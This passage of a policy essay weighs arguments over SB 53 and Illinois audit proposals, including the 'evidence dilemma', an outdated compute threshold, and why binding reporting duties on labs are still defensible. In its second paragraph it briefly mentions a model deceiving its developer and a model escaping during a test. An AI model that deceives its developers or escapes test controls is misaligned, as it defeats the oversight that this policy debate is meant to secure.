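Opponents of strict rules argue that nobody yet knows which safeguards work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma", because acting too soon may entrench ineffective policies and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence first, by letting companies design their own practices and giving governments the means to check them. Dean Ball, who was on the report's advisory group and now works at OpenAI, has argued that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. The Computer & Communications Industry Association adds that no established system exists for the audits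 Illinois wants.

SB 53 itself is good evidence for this view. Legislators tried to anticipate a model that deceived its developer, yet the act's wording apparently does not cover the first well-known case of a model escaping during a test. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations is also becoming outdated. Jared Kaplan wrote on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models may be among the most capable in the world and still not count as "frontier models" under the act.

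But this argument counts against fixing technical details in a statute much more than against binding duties in general. Lawmakers don't need to know which safeguard is best to require labs to report an escape, keep records, admit inspectors and tell the truth. Arnold and Llerena want legislators to let agencies update the definitions, so that a badly drawn threshold can be fixed in months instead of years. Waiting also delays protection. If brands had signed a binding contract after the Bangladeshi factory fires of 2010, repairs could have begun more than two years earlier.
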